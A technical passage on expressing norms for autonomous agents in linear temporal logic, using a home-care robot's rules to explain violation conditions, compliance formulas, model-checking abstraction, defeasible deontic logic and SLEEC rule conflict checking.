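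The proof does not depend on time, so it also applies to CTL* and other logics with ordinary negation. SDL avoids the problem because O p can be true at a world where p is false, so we can check what is required separately from whether the agent did it. With an LTL formula that is true of exactly the compliant runs, we can check only whether the agent did what was required.

Suppose that in one flat R1 is in force and the robot stays out of the bedroom. In another flat there is no rule about the bedroom, and the robot stays out because its charger is in the hall. The two runs may be identical, and identical runs satisfy the same LTL formulas, so we cannot use a formula about the run to determine whether R1 is in force.

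LTL thus describes compliance with a norm, not the norm itself. Neufeld and colleagues call a formula a compliance specification if it is true of exactly the runs on which the agent breaks no norm in a given set. Such a formula does not always exist, because LTL cannot define every set of runs. In a standard example, no formula with p as its only label can require p to hold at every even-numbered step without restricting the odd ones.

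Many applications only need to describe compliance. *Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2018) defines a record of events as compliant with an LTL formula if it satisfies the formula, and explicitly sets aside obligations, duties and other normative concepts. If a regulation has several rules, their formulas are joined with "and". This is enough for an auditor checking whether a log of events complies, but it does not show whether an act that broke no rule was explicitly permitted or unregulated.

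### From violations of states to violations of runs

In deontic logic, the strategy of describing what would count as a breach goes back to Anderson, who reduced "p is obligatory" to "without p, a violation necessarily occurs". In a survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics* issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Logan and Dastani describe how designers of multi-agent systems turned this idea into rules that classify states as violations and further rules that attach a sanction to each violation.

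Rules about single states are not enough for norms with deadlines. Whether a robot sitting silently in the hall at noon is in breach depends on what happened earlier, for example on whether the resident missed a tablet at eleven. As the survey points out, more than one path can lead to the same state, so one has to judge such norms on runs.

A violation condition, which extends Anderson's idea, is a temporal formula true of exactly the runs on which the agent breaks a given norm. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler cite Anderson as their inspiration and attach a numerical penalty to each condition as the sanction. Violation conditions differ from his reduction in two ways. Anderson's formula itself states the obligation, whereas here the engineer decides which formula corresponds to the norm and records that decision outside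 the logic. Each norm also has its own condition, so the engineer can tell which norm the agent broke.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give violation conditions for three kinds of obligation. Let b be the trigger, a the content of the obligation and d the deadline, each a condition on a single state.

A **punctual obligation** is the plain conditional obligation O(a|b), under which a has to be true whenever b is. A run violates it if F(b ∧ ¬a) holds, meaning that b is eventually true while a is false. Neufeld and her co-authors train agents to play Pac-Man, a game in which the player can sometimes eat ghosts. Their "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts at any time. Its trigger b is always true, so the violation condition reduces to "eventually the player eats a ghost".

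A run violates a **maintenance obligation** if it satisfies F(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)). Once b has occurred, a has to stay true until the deadline d. The part in the inner brackets means that a fails at some moment and d has not occurred at any earlier moment from b onward. R5 has this form if the labels record only the moments at which the resident asks for privacy and later lifts the request. The trigger b is then the request, the content a is that the robot sends no message, and the deadline d is the lifting of the request. The robot breaks R5 if it sends a message after the request and before the resident lifts it.

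**Achievement obligation: F(b ∧ (¬a U d)).** Once the trigger b occurs, a must happen before the deadline d. The formula is true of runs that violate this obligation, where d arrives and a has not happened at any moment from b up to then. The "hungry" norm in Pac-Man requires the player, who starts with a score of 0, to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. An act before the trigger does not count, so a robot cannot discharge R4 by messaging the nurse in the morning about a tablet that the resident will miss in the afternoon.

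The definition of U also determines what happens at the deadline. Under these formulas, the content of a maintenance obligation must still be true when d first becomes true, and an achievement must come strictly before that moment. In the 2018 survey, by contrast, an act at the deadline is in time, and a prohibition no longer applies at its deadline. Either convention works, but an engineer who combines formulas from both sources may give the robot one step too many or too few.

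### From violation to compliance

We get the compliance formula by negating the violation condition. The negation of "eventually p" is "always not p", and the negation of p U q is ¬p R ¬q, where R is the "release" operator.

| Obligation | Violation condition | Compliance formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | F(b ∧ ¬a) | G(b → a) |
| Maintenance until d | F(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)) | G(b → (d R a)) |
| Achievement before d | F(b ∧ (¬a U d)) | G(b → (a R ¬d)) |

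The maintenance formula means that after each trigger, a holds up to and including the moment when the deadline d first holds, or forever if d never holds. The achievement formula means that after each trigger, d stays false up to and including the moment when a first holds, or forever if a never holds.

All three compliance formulas are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any run that violates one of them does so within a finite initial segment, and no continuation can remove the violation. A run that violates a punctual obligation contains a state in which b is true and a is false. A run that violates a maintenance obligation contains a finite stretch from a trigger to a moment at which a fails, with no deadline earlier in the stretch. A run that violates an achievement obligation contains a finite stretch from a trigger to a deadline, with no a before the deadline.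 The argument depends on a, b and d being conditions on single states. If the content of a duty were "eventually the nurse replies", no finite stretch would contain the whole violation.

The survey reaches the same result using statements about the past. It defines a state as violating an obligation with a deadline if the deadline has arrived, a is false, and a has not been true since the trigger. A run complies if it never enters such a state, so compliance can be written as G applied to a statement about the past. The survey identifies formulas of this form with the safety properties that a monitor can enforce by halting the system before a forbidden operation.

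Without the deadline, the norm becomes a liveness property. G(b → F a) means that a follows every trigger b sooner or later, and we can extend any finite beginning of a run to satisfy it by making a true from then on. The violation condition is F(b ∧ G¬a), which requires a to stay false forever from some trigger onward.

If the deadline d never arrives, ¬a U d is never true, so the agent cannot break the achievement obligation. Suppose the robot has to tell the nurse "before her shift ends", but the model contains no event that ends a shift. The robot can then stay silent for ever and still comply. An engineer who uses this formula should check separately that the deadline always arrives.

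The difference also matters when monitoring a robot as it runs. The survey describes monitors that read a run state by state and return "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For G(b → F a), the verdict stays inconclusive forever because the robot may still act or fail to act. For an achievement obligation with a deadline, the monitor reports a violation as soon as the deadline passes without the act.

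Violation conditions and compliance formulas are interchangeable for checking a finished model, because each is the negation of the other, but the choice between them matters in reinforcement learning. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler penalise violations rather than reward compliance. They explain that an agent rewarded for satisfying a compliance formula also collects the reward while the norm is not in force, because it then complies without doing anything. The agent can therefore learn to prolong its run to collect more.

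A penalty system also has to count breaches, which a formula that begins with F can't do because it is true after the first breach, however many follow. Neufeld and her co-authors translate each violation condition into a finite automaton that reads the states of the run and enters a final state at a breach. After a breach of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its starting state until the next trigger. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it goes back only one state, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can break it again at the next step.

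### R1 and R4 in LTL

R1 is a punctual obligation, triggered when there is no consent. We can write R2's exception for fall alarms into the trigger by hand, which gives these formulas:

- **Violation of R1:** F(¬consent ∧ ¬alarm ∧ bedroom)
- **Compliance with R1:** G((¬consent ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬bedroom)

The following two runs test them.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall, no consent | Hall, consent |
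| 1 | Hall, no consent, alarm | Bedroom, consent |
| 2 | Bedroom, no consent, alarm | Bedroom, consent withdrawn, no alarm |
| 3 and after | Hall, no consent | Hall, no consent |

Run 1 complies. The robot is in the bedroom without consent at step 2, but the alarm is on, so the trigger is false. Run 2 violates R1 at step 2 but satisfies R3 because the robot leaves at step 3.

Run 2 also shows that R1 may be too strict. If the model lets residents withdraw consent at any time, a model checker will find a similar violation of R1 for every robot that ever enters the bedroom by consent alone. The formula matches the wording of R1, so a household that wants a more lenient rule has to change the norm, for example by allowing the robot a step or two to leave after consent ends.

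R4 is an achievement obligation with a deadline of five steps. LTL has no clock, but we can count steps with the operator X ("next"). Let "missed" be true only at the step when the resident misses a dose, let "nurse" be true when the robot messages the nurse, and let X⁵ stand for five X's in a row.

- **Violation of R4:** F(missed ∧ ¬nurse ∧ X¬nurse ∧ XX¬nurse ∧ … ∧ X⁵¬nurse)
- **Compliance with R4:** G(missed → (nurse ∨ X nurse ∨ XX nurse ∨ … ∨ X⁵ nurse))

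Suppose the resident misses only the tablet at step 2. The deadline for the message is then step 7. The table compares R4 with the version that has no deadline.

| When the robot messages the nurse | R4 with its deadline | G(missed → F nurse) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | Complies | True |
| Step 8 | Violates, settled at step 7 | True |
| Never | Violates, settled at step 7 | False, but no finite beginning settles it |

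"Missed" needs a careful definition. If the label stayed true while the tablet remained untaken, each of those steps would trigger the obligation again, and the robot would have to keep messaging the nurse at least once every six steps.

For long deadlines, counting with X becomes clumsy. According to the 2018 survey, the time needed to check an LTL formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length but only linearly with the model's size. An engineer may therefore prefer to build a timer into the model and use its alarm as the deadline d. Because an achievement must come strictly before d, the timer for R4 should go off six steps after the missed dose, not five.

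A single timer can also give wrong verdicts when the reporting periods for two doses overlap. Suppose the resident misses a tablet at step 2 and the robot messages the nurse at step 3, but the timer still goes off at step 8. If the resident misses another tablet at step 6, the robot has until step 11 to report it. But the formula F(missed ∧ (¬nurse U d)) treats the alarm at step 8 as the deadline, so a second message at step 9 counts as late. Giving each dose its own timer solves this, as does the formula with X, which counts from each missed dose separately.

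## What a proof on a simplified model establishes

Every detail an engineer adds to a model multiplies the number of states a model checker has to search. A timer for R4 that counts from zero to six can make the model seven times as large, and adding a second one can bring the total increase to 49 times. Engineers call this the state explosion problem. According to *Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, the most widely used way to simplify a model is existential abstraction, which yields an over-approximating abstraction.

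### Abstraction maps

Let M be the detailed model, whose states are called concrete, and let N be the simplified one. An abstraction map h assigns to each concrete state s an abstract state h(s), and usually many concrete states share one abstract state. N over-approximates M if three conditions hold:

1. s and h(s) have the same labels, at least among those that the norm mentions.
2. If s is an initial state of M, then h(s) is an initial state of N.
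3. If M has a transition from s to t, then N has a transition from h(s) to h(t).

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use conditions 2 and 3 as their definition and write their formulas in terms of the abstract states' values. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, adds the requirement that merged states have identical labels. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) requires merged states to agree only on the labels that appear in the formula, so an engineer proving R1 can ignore the robot's battery level.

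N may have more transitions than condition 3 requires. The most accurate N for a given h has only the required transitions, but Clarke and his co-authors found that it was often impossible to compute, because computing it requires a representation of M, which may be too large to build. They therefore derive a somewhat coarser N directly from the program text. One of their examples was a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

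### Why universal properties carry over

Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of M. Then h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of N with the same relevant labels:

- By condition 2, h(s₀) is an initial state of N.
- By condition 3, N has a transition from each state in the sequence to the next.
- By condition 1, the labels agree at every step.

Whether an LTL formula is true of a run depends only on the labels the formula mentions. So if a formula is true of every run of N, it is true of the abstract counterpart of each run of M, and therefore of the run itself. Clarke and colleagues prove this preservation theorem for all CTL* formulas in which A ("all runs") is the only quantifier over runs and negation applies only to labels. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends the approach to models with continuous time, where the proof must also match transitions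 in which time passes and no agent acts.

The theorem holds in one direction only. If N violates the formula, M may still satisfy it, because the violating run may be spurious, meaning it matches no run of M.

The theorem also relates N only to M, which is itself a model. Suppose the robot's wheels can slip and carry it over the bedroom threshold, but M has no transition for this. A proof on N then covers only robots whose wheels never slip. To rely on the proof in the flat, the engineer needs separate reason to believe that M includes everything the physical robot can do.

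### Proving R1 with three abstract states

Suppose the bedroom has a motorised door. Let "cleared" mean that there is consent or an alarm, so that R1 becomes G(¬cleared → ¬bedroom). M records which of five rooms the robot is in, its battery level in whole percentages from 0 to 100, whether the door is open, whether there is consent and whether there is an alarm. This gives 5 × 101 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4,040 states. The system follows these rules:

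- The robot starts outside the bedroom with the door shut.
- It can enter only if the door is already open, and does not itself check for consent or an alarm.
- The door opens only if the robot is cleared.
- Clearance can end only while the robot is outside and the door stays shut.

The last rule is an agreement with the resident, and avoids the problem of consent that ends while the robot is at the bedside. Three abstract states cover everything that can happen:

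| Abstract state | Concrete states | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | Outside, not cleared, door shut | Barred, Cleared |
| Cleared | Outside, cleared, door open or shut | Barred, Cleared, Visiting |
| Visiting | In the bedroom, cleared | Cleared, Visiting |

The table omits two kinds of concrete state, Unguarded and Intruding. In Unguarded, the robot is outside the bedroom without clearance and the door is open. In Intruding, the robot is in the bedroom without clearance. No transition leads to either from the three states in the table, so the model checker never reaches them. R1 therefore holds on N, and by the theorem it holds on all runs of M.

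N has spurious runs. In one, the robot goes in and out of the bedroom forever without charging its battery. This run doesn't affect the proof, because it doesn't violate R1.

Suppose the engineer also drops the door from the abstraction. Barred and Unguarded have the same labels for R1, so they merge. An Unguarded robot can drive straight into the bedroom, so by condition 3 the merged state must have a transition to Intruding. The model checker reports a violation in which the robot waits outside without clearance and is in the bedroom one step later. This run is spurious, since the real door is always shut when the robot has no clearance.

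Grumberg describes how software can detect and repair this. The software starts with the concrete initial states that belong to the first abstract state of the reported run, computes which of their successors belong to the second, and continues along the run. If no concrete states are left, the run is spurious. Here this happens after one step, because no Barred state has a successor in Intruding. The software then splits the merged state to separate the states in which the real runs got stuck (Barred) from those that supplied the misleading transition (Unguarded). This puts the door back into the model. The cycle repeats until the software finds a proof or a genuine violation, which must happen if M is finite. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* reports experiments with this method, including one on a Fujitsu hardware design of about 10,000 lines of code.

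An engineer may need more than one abstraction to prove everything they want to prove about a system. To verify a program that multiplies 16-bit numbers, Clarke and his co-authors replaced one factor and the running total with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. Together, the five remainders determine any 16-bit result. The checks took less than half an hour, but the formula allowed the program to report an overflow instead of a result, so a program that always reported an overflow would have passed. They ruled this out with another abstraction that kept only the approximate size of each number. R1 has a similar loophole, because a robot that never moves complies with it.

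### Proving that something will happen

Over-approximation can be used to prove liveness properties as well as safety properties, because the proof above does not depend on which kind the property is. As Grumberg notes, both kinds can be universal, meaning that they are requirements on all runs. If an engineer proves on N that the robot eventually tells the nurse about every missed dose, the same is true of M.

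A formula can be true on M but impossible to prove on N. Suppose the robot always messages the nurse three steps after a missed dose, passing through the states Missed, Wait 1, Wait 2 and Notify. The two waiting states have the same labels, so we may merge them into one state, Waiting. The transition from Wait 1 to Wait 2 then becomes a loop from Waiting to itself, so N has a run on which the robot waits forever. The formula G(missed → F nurse) is therefore false on N, although it is true on M.

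Grumberg gives the same kind of example with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into "go" creates a spurious run in which the light never turns red again.

The version of R4 with a deadline is a safety property, but it also fails on the merged model because the robot can stay in Waiting for more than five steps. R1 was easier to prove because it only requires that no step leads into a forbidden state. Both versions of R4 depend on the robot making progress, and the merged model no longer includes the number of steps left before the message.

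If the engineer keeps Wait 1 and Wait 2 apart, both versions become provable. The engineer can also assume that the robot never stays in Waiting forever, and prove separately that M satisfies this assumption. That is enough to prove G(missed → F nurse), but not R4 with its deadline, since the robot could still wait for 600 steps and then send the message.

### Claims that some run exists

An engineer may also want to check that the robot can reach the bedside at all. This existential claim, EF bedroom, can be true of N and false of M. Suppose the robot starts with a flat battery and its charger is broken, so it never moves. M still contains states with a charged battery from which the robot could enter, so N has a transition from Cleared to Visiting. The model checker therefore finds a run into the bedroom that no run of M matches. Whether the robot can use a permission such as R2 is also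 an existential question.

A negative answer is reliable. If no run of N reaches the bedroom, no run of M does either, because "no run reaches the bedroom" is a universal claim.

The same problem arises with deadlocks, which are states that the system cannot leave. An abstract state has a successor if even one of its concrete states does, so merging states can hide a deadlock. Clarke and his co-authors recommend proving a stronger property, that the system makes progress on every run. In a footnote, one of them adds that people should want this anyway, since he prefers systems that will do something useful to systems that might. For the robot, this means proving AF bedroom on N, which implies that M has a run into the bedroom. But AF bedroom is far too strong for a robot that should enter the bedroom only when somebody needs it.

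### Comparisons between runs

Other claims begin with "all" but do not carry over from N to M, because they compare runs. Suppose the household wants the robot's visits to be as short as possible, and the engineer asks whether the robot knocks first on all the shortest visits. In M, a visit takes six steps if the robot knocks and four if it doesn't, so the answer is no. Suppose N merges the six steps of the visit with a knock into one state but keeps the four steps of the other visit separate. N then has a spurious one-step visit that follows a knock. This is the shortest visit in N, so the answer becomes yes.

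The theorem doesn't apply because whether a visit is among the shortest depends on which other visits are possible, and N adds visits. Hansson's conditional obligations have the same form, since they concern what is true in all the best worlds where a condition holds. If a spurious run ranks above every real one, it can change what the agent apparently ought to do. The same problem arises for theories that compare an agent's actions by their value.

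Some comparisons between runs do carry over from N to M. If every pair of runs of N satisfies a condition that depends only on their labels, so does every pair of runs of M, because we can apply h to both runs. One such condition is that the lengths of two visits never differ by more than ten steps. However, merging states often makes such conditions hard to prove, for the same reason as with R4.

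### When merged states have different labels

Condition 1 is sometimes too strict. Suppose the engineer divides the floor into squares, and one square lies across the bedroom threshold. It contains positions both inside and outside the bedroom, but N represents them as a single state.

For R1, the square must count as part of the bedroom. If it counts as outside, the engineer may prove R1 for a robot that regularly stops just inside the door. In general, an abstract state should carry a forbidden label if any of its concrete states has it, and a required label only if all of them do. This over-approximates the forbidden fact and under-approximates the required one. Every violation in M then still has a counterpart in N, though N may also contain spurious violations.

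For a norm with a condition, how we label abstract states depends on each label's role in the compliance formula. R1 is equivalent to G(cleared ∨ ¬bedroom). Clearance excuses the robot, so an abstract state is labelled "cleared" only if all its concrete states are. In R4, "missed" triggers the duty and "nurse" fulfils it. An abstract state therefore has the label "missed" if any of its concrete states has it, and "nurse" only if all of them do.

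R5 forbids the message that R4 requires. Suppose N merges the state in which the robot sends the message with the one just before it. The merged state must count as sending when checking R5 but must not when checking R4. To check both norms on one abstraction, the engineer needs two labels, "certainly sends" and "possibly sends". Grumberg's models do this by treating p and ¬p as separate labels. An abstract state gets a label only if all its concrete states have it, so it may get neither.

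### Bisimulation, and may and must transitions

For existential claims, N must not have transitions that M lacks. One way to ensure this is bisimulation, which adds a converse to condition 3 requiring that if N has a transition from h(s) to some abstract state, then s has a transition to a concrete state that h maps there. Merged states must also have the same labels, and every initial state of N must stand for some initial state of M. We can then match any run of N with a run of M, one step at a time. Universal and existential claims are true of N exactly when they are true of M. Claims about the shortest visits also carry over if the labels record how long a visit lasts.

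The drawback is that far fewer states can merge. In the door example, a robot with a flat battery can't enter the bedroom, so it must be in a different abstract state from a robot that can. If every move uses one percent of the battery, robots at 1% and 2% must also be in different states, because only the second can go in and come out again without charging. By the same reasoning, nearly all 101 battery levels must stay separate. Clarke and his co-authors proved preservation in both directions under an even stricter condition, where a transition in N requires transitions between all the corresponding concrete states. They concluded that exact abstractions generally allow too little simplification to be useful.

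Another remedy is to give N two kinds of transition. N has a **may transition** from one abstract state to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a transition into the second, and a **must transition** if every concrete state in the first has one. Models of this type are called modal transition systems, and *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) defines them by the requirement that every must transition is also a may transition. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), M then has all the behaviours built from must transitions, and all of M's behaviours are among those built from may transitions.

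A model checker can use the may transitions to prove universal claims and the must transitions to prove existential ones. In the door example, there is a may transition from Cleared to Visiting but no must transition, because the door might be shut or the battery flat. The claim that the robot can enter at the next step is therefore indefinite, rather than true or false. If the engineer separates out the cleared states with an open door and a charged battery, those states have a must transition to Visiting, and the claim can be proved for them.

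With these models, both true and false are reliable answers, even for formulas that mix A and E. But the engineer needs special model-checking algorithms and has to split further if the answer is indefinite. Grumberg considers this worth the effort, partly because the method also lets the engineer check components separately. For example, the engineer can treat the door controller alone as an abstraction of the whole system. All its transitions are may transitions, because the robot or the resident might prevent them, and all labels that belong only to the other components are undetermined. Any definite answer holds for the whole system, and the engineer has to combine only the parts that lead to indefinite answers with the other components.

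Must transitions can still be too strict. Suppose an abstract state merges two positions in the bedroom, and the robot can move only to the hall from one and only to the bathroom from the other. There is then no must transition to either room, although the robot can leave the bedroom from both positions. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) discusses models with "hypertransitions", which guarantee a move into some member of a set of abstract states. A hypertransition to the set containing the hall and the bathroom proves that the robot can leave. But the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of abstract states, so a tool that checks them all may lose much of the benefit of merging.

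## Permissions and exceptions

The proof of R1 on three abstract states used the label "cleared", meaning there is consent or an alarm. The label includes the alarm because R2 permits the robot to be in the bedroom during a fall alarm. R2 therefore affects the proof even though it has no formula of its own. An engineer compiles a strong permission away by adding its exception to the condition of the norm it limits and then dropping the permission.

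### Folding an exception into a norm

Neufeld and colleagues give the general recipe. Suppose p is always obligatory, but a strong permission allows ¬p when q is true. We can replace both norms with the single obligation O(p|¬q). For the robot, R1 is O(¬bedroom|¬consent), and adding R2 turns it into O(¬bedroom|¬consent ∧ ¬alarm). The compliance formula is

G(bedroom → (consent ∨ alarm)).

This is the earlier LTL formula for R1 in another form. It is still a safety property, and proving it for an over-approximating model also proves it for the detailed model.

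An exception can only add to the set of compliant runs, so an existing proof that the robot never enters without consent still covers R1 after the household adds R2. If the household later withdraws R2, a proof of the weaker formula, which includes the exception, is no longer enough.

Real regulations have many exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) studies the US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, and another exempts donations of source plasma. Merged, they require a test for every donation that is not source plasma. A third rule requires banks to use a screening test kit for the test. It applies only where the test is required, so source plasma is exempt from it too. In the full regulation, the testing rule has six exceptions, which other sentences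 qualify further. Since one sentence can be an exception to several others, the merged obligation can be exponentially larger than the original text.

Dinesh and colleagues therefore keep the rules separate. Their program reads a blood bank's records and attaches notes to each moment in them. Whenever a donation is source plasma, the program notes that the bank need not test it, whether or not the bank does. The duty to test then applies only to donations without such a note. In their example, a bank tests a plasma donation but fails to test an ordinary one, and only the missing test counts as a breach. Every run conforms to the permission, but the permission narrows the duty to test.

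### Defeasible deontic logic

Someone still has to work out which exceptions apply in which situations. Neufeld and colleagues leave this to defeasible deontic logic, in which a new fact can remove a conclusion that followed before. The logic has these parts:

| Part | What it does | Example for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Describes the situation | The resident has pressed the emergency button |
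| Strict rule | Gives a conclusion that always follows | A robot at the bedside is in the bedroom |
| Defeasible rule | Gives a conclusion that follows unless there is evidence against it | R1: without consent, the robot must be outside the bedroom |
| Defeater | Blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite | R2: an alarm blocks the duty to be outside |
| Superiority relation | Determines which of two conflicting rules prevails | R4 prevails over R5, if the household decides so |
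| "Counts as" rule | Classifies one thing as another in a given context | Pressing the emergency button counts as a fall alarm |

"Counts as" rules, also called constitutive norms, connect the terms of a norm with what a machine can observe. A sensor can detect that someone has pressed a button, but a rule has to determine that the press counts as an alarm.

Suppose the robot is at the bedside, there is no consent, and the resident has pressed the button. We can work out whether the robot ought to be outside as follows:

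1. Pressing the button counts as a fall alarm, so there is an alarm.
2. There is no consent, so R1 supports the conclusion that the robot ought to be outside.
3. There is an alarm, so R2 opposes that conclusion, and the superiority relation does not rank R1 above R2.
4. The conclusion is therefore not provable, and the robot is not in breach.

If the resident has not pressed the button, nothing opposes R1, and we can prove that the robot ought to be outside. We cannot prove that it is outside, because it is at the bedside. Neufeld and colleagues define a violation as a case where we can prove an obligation but not its content. The theorem prover SPINdle can do this reasoning in time that grows linearly with the number and length of the rules.

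The superiority relation matters when two duties collide. If R4 requires a message now and R5 forbids it, ranking R4 higher makes the duty to notify the nurse provable. Without a ranking, neither duty is provable. (Conflicts with no agreed priority need other methods.)

### Turning the rules into a temporal formula

A model checker needs a temporal formula, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that produces one from the defeasible rules. It works as follows:

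1. List every set of labels that a state could have.
2. For each set, ask the prover what is obligatory in a state with those labels.
3. If the prover cannot show that some obligation is met, mark the set as bad.
4. For each bad set, write a formula stating that the agent is never in a state with those labels, and join all these formulas with "and".

With the labels "consent", "alarm" and "bedroom", there are eight sets. Four of them lack "bedroom", so the robot is outside and R1 is met. These are the other four:

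| Labels | Must the robot be outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom | Yes, by R1 | Bad |
| bedroom, consent | No, R1 does not apply | Allowed |
| bedroom, alarm | No, R2 blocks R1 | Allowed |
| bedroom, consent, alarm | No, R1 does not apply | Allowed |

The only bad set gives G¬(bedroom ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬alarm), which is equivalent to the formula we wrote by hand.

Labels missing from a set must count as false, both when we query the prover and when we write the formula. Neufeld and colleagues' published formula lists only the labels that are present. Taken literally, it would turn the bad set into G¬bedroom, which would keep the robot out of the bedroom even when it has consent.

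This correction secures their guarantee that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it violates no norm. A moment's set of labels is bad exactly when a violation occurs at that moment. The norms may mention only the labels and whatever "counts as" rules define from them.

The disadvantage is that the number of sets doubles with every label. Three labels give eight sets, 20 give about a million, and 40 give about a trillion. But the algorithm has to run only once, before the agent starts learning. An earlier system by Neufeld and colleagues, the normative supervisor, calls the prover while the agent acts, which slows the agent down. The supervisor also blocks only immediate violations, so it can't steer the agent away from later ones.

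In the dispute over the invented Privacy Act, Governatori complained that people must do the legal reasoning before they can write the LTL formulas. The algorithm also partly resolves this problem, because if the household adds an exception, the engineer adds one rule and runs the algorithm again. The engineer still has to express each norm correctly as a rule.

### When the labels do not identify the action

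Many norms are about actions, but the formula can contain only the labels of states. Neufeld and colleagues therefore describe each action by what is true just before and just after it. A second algorithm forbids the action by forbidding that change. This works only if no other action produces the same change.

They tested the method on a simple game in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. The merchant earns rewards for extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks, picking them up, and delivering them. One set of norms requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly to the environment, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. A strong permission allows the merchant to pick up wood if it isn't carrying any.

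Picking up wood is easy to identify because no other action on wood changes the label of the merchant's cell to "collected". The algorithm's formula forbids this change while the merchant is carrying wood. The best path that satisfies the formula matches the behaviour under the normative supervisor. On this path the merchant still cuts down a second tree, because extracting the wood earns a small reward even though the merchant then has to leave it behind.

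In a stricter version, extracting wood also counts as deforestation, and permission to pick up wood implies permission to extract it. The algorithm handles this chain of permissions correctly. On the map used, the merchant extracts and picks up wood from only one tree, as it does under the supervisor. But the algorithm has to represent extraction as being at a tree and then, one step later, being at wood. This formula is too broad because it also covers walking from a tree to wood that is already lying in the next cell. A merchant carrying wood is then forbidden to take that step, although walking past wood does no harm.

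A description that fits too many actions is more dangerous when the norm requires an action. Suppose we describe "the robot notifies the nurse" as a change from "the nurse does not know" to "the nurse knows". If a relative phones the nurse at that step, the robot's duty counts as done under the formula, even if the robot sent no message. Adding a label that is true only when the robot sends a message prevents this but makes the model larger.

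The merchant example shows that the formulas permit the intended behaviour, but it doesn't show that a learning agent would find that behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths by hand because the software for enforcing such formulas was still under development.

### Rules for lawyers and engineers

Lawyers, ethicists and care workers know which exceptions a robot needs, but few of them can write defeasible or temporal logic. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a language with such experts and describe it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). The language's rules are called SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five kinds of requirement in the title. A rule has the form "when trigger then response", often with a time limit, and can have exceptions that begin with "unless".

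In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues use the language for a prototype home-care robot. One of its rules is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". MealTime, InformUser and RemindLater are events, which happen at an instant. The condition userOccupied is a measure, a value that the robot can look up at any time.

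Exceptions can have exceptions. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules for a robot that helps people dress, the robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is underdressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is very distressed, in which case it opens them after all. The last exception whose condition is true determines the response. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, remove every "unless" before analysing the rules, by the same method that merged R2 into R1. The curtain rule becomes three rules:

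- If the user is neither underdressed nor very distressed, open the curtains.
- If the user is underdressed but not very distressed, refuse.
- If the user is very distressed, open the curtains.

"Unless" is easy to mistranslate. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises earlier formalisations that treat it as "or", because these become inconsistent when a rule has several exceptions. In R1, for example, "Stay out, unless there is consent, unless there is an alarm" could become "out or consent or alarm", which is what the household means. But translating each exception separately gives "out or consent" and "out or alarm", which must both be true, so a robot with consent but no alarm has to stay out. The paper proposes writing "unless … in which case …" so that each exception has its own response. Ordinary logic may be enough for rules in this restricted form. *Social, Legal, Ethical,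 Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic, but accepts that specialised logics are valuable for more complex norms.

When a rule has no time limit, Getir Yaman and colleagues allow the response to come after any delay, which makes the rule a liveness requirement. Feng and colleagues treat a missing limit as zero, so the response must come at once, which makes the same rule a safety property. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, a ban must have a time limit because it would otherwise disable the action permanently. The experts who used the language named this as its main constraint. R1 has no time limit, so the language can't express it directly.

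### Checking the rules against each other

Experts who write rules separately can easily contradict one another. The home-care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but if the user has fallen and does not agree to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after the fall, the call is due by minute three, but the ban lasts until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the call.

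Getir Yaman and colleagues find such conflicts by combining two rules in a formal model and using a model checker to search for a point where nothing can happen, or only time can pass. In their example, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute when its battery is critical and the air is cool, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The model checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery becomes critical, the drone is stuck 47 seconds later. A rule is redundant if the other rule in the pair already enforces it. For example, a duty to sound the alarm at some point is redundant if the drone must already sound it within two seconds.

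Five experts wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot, and the researchers added four rules for the drone and seven for the robot. The results were:

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

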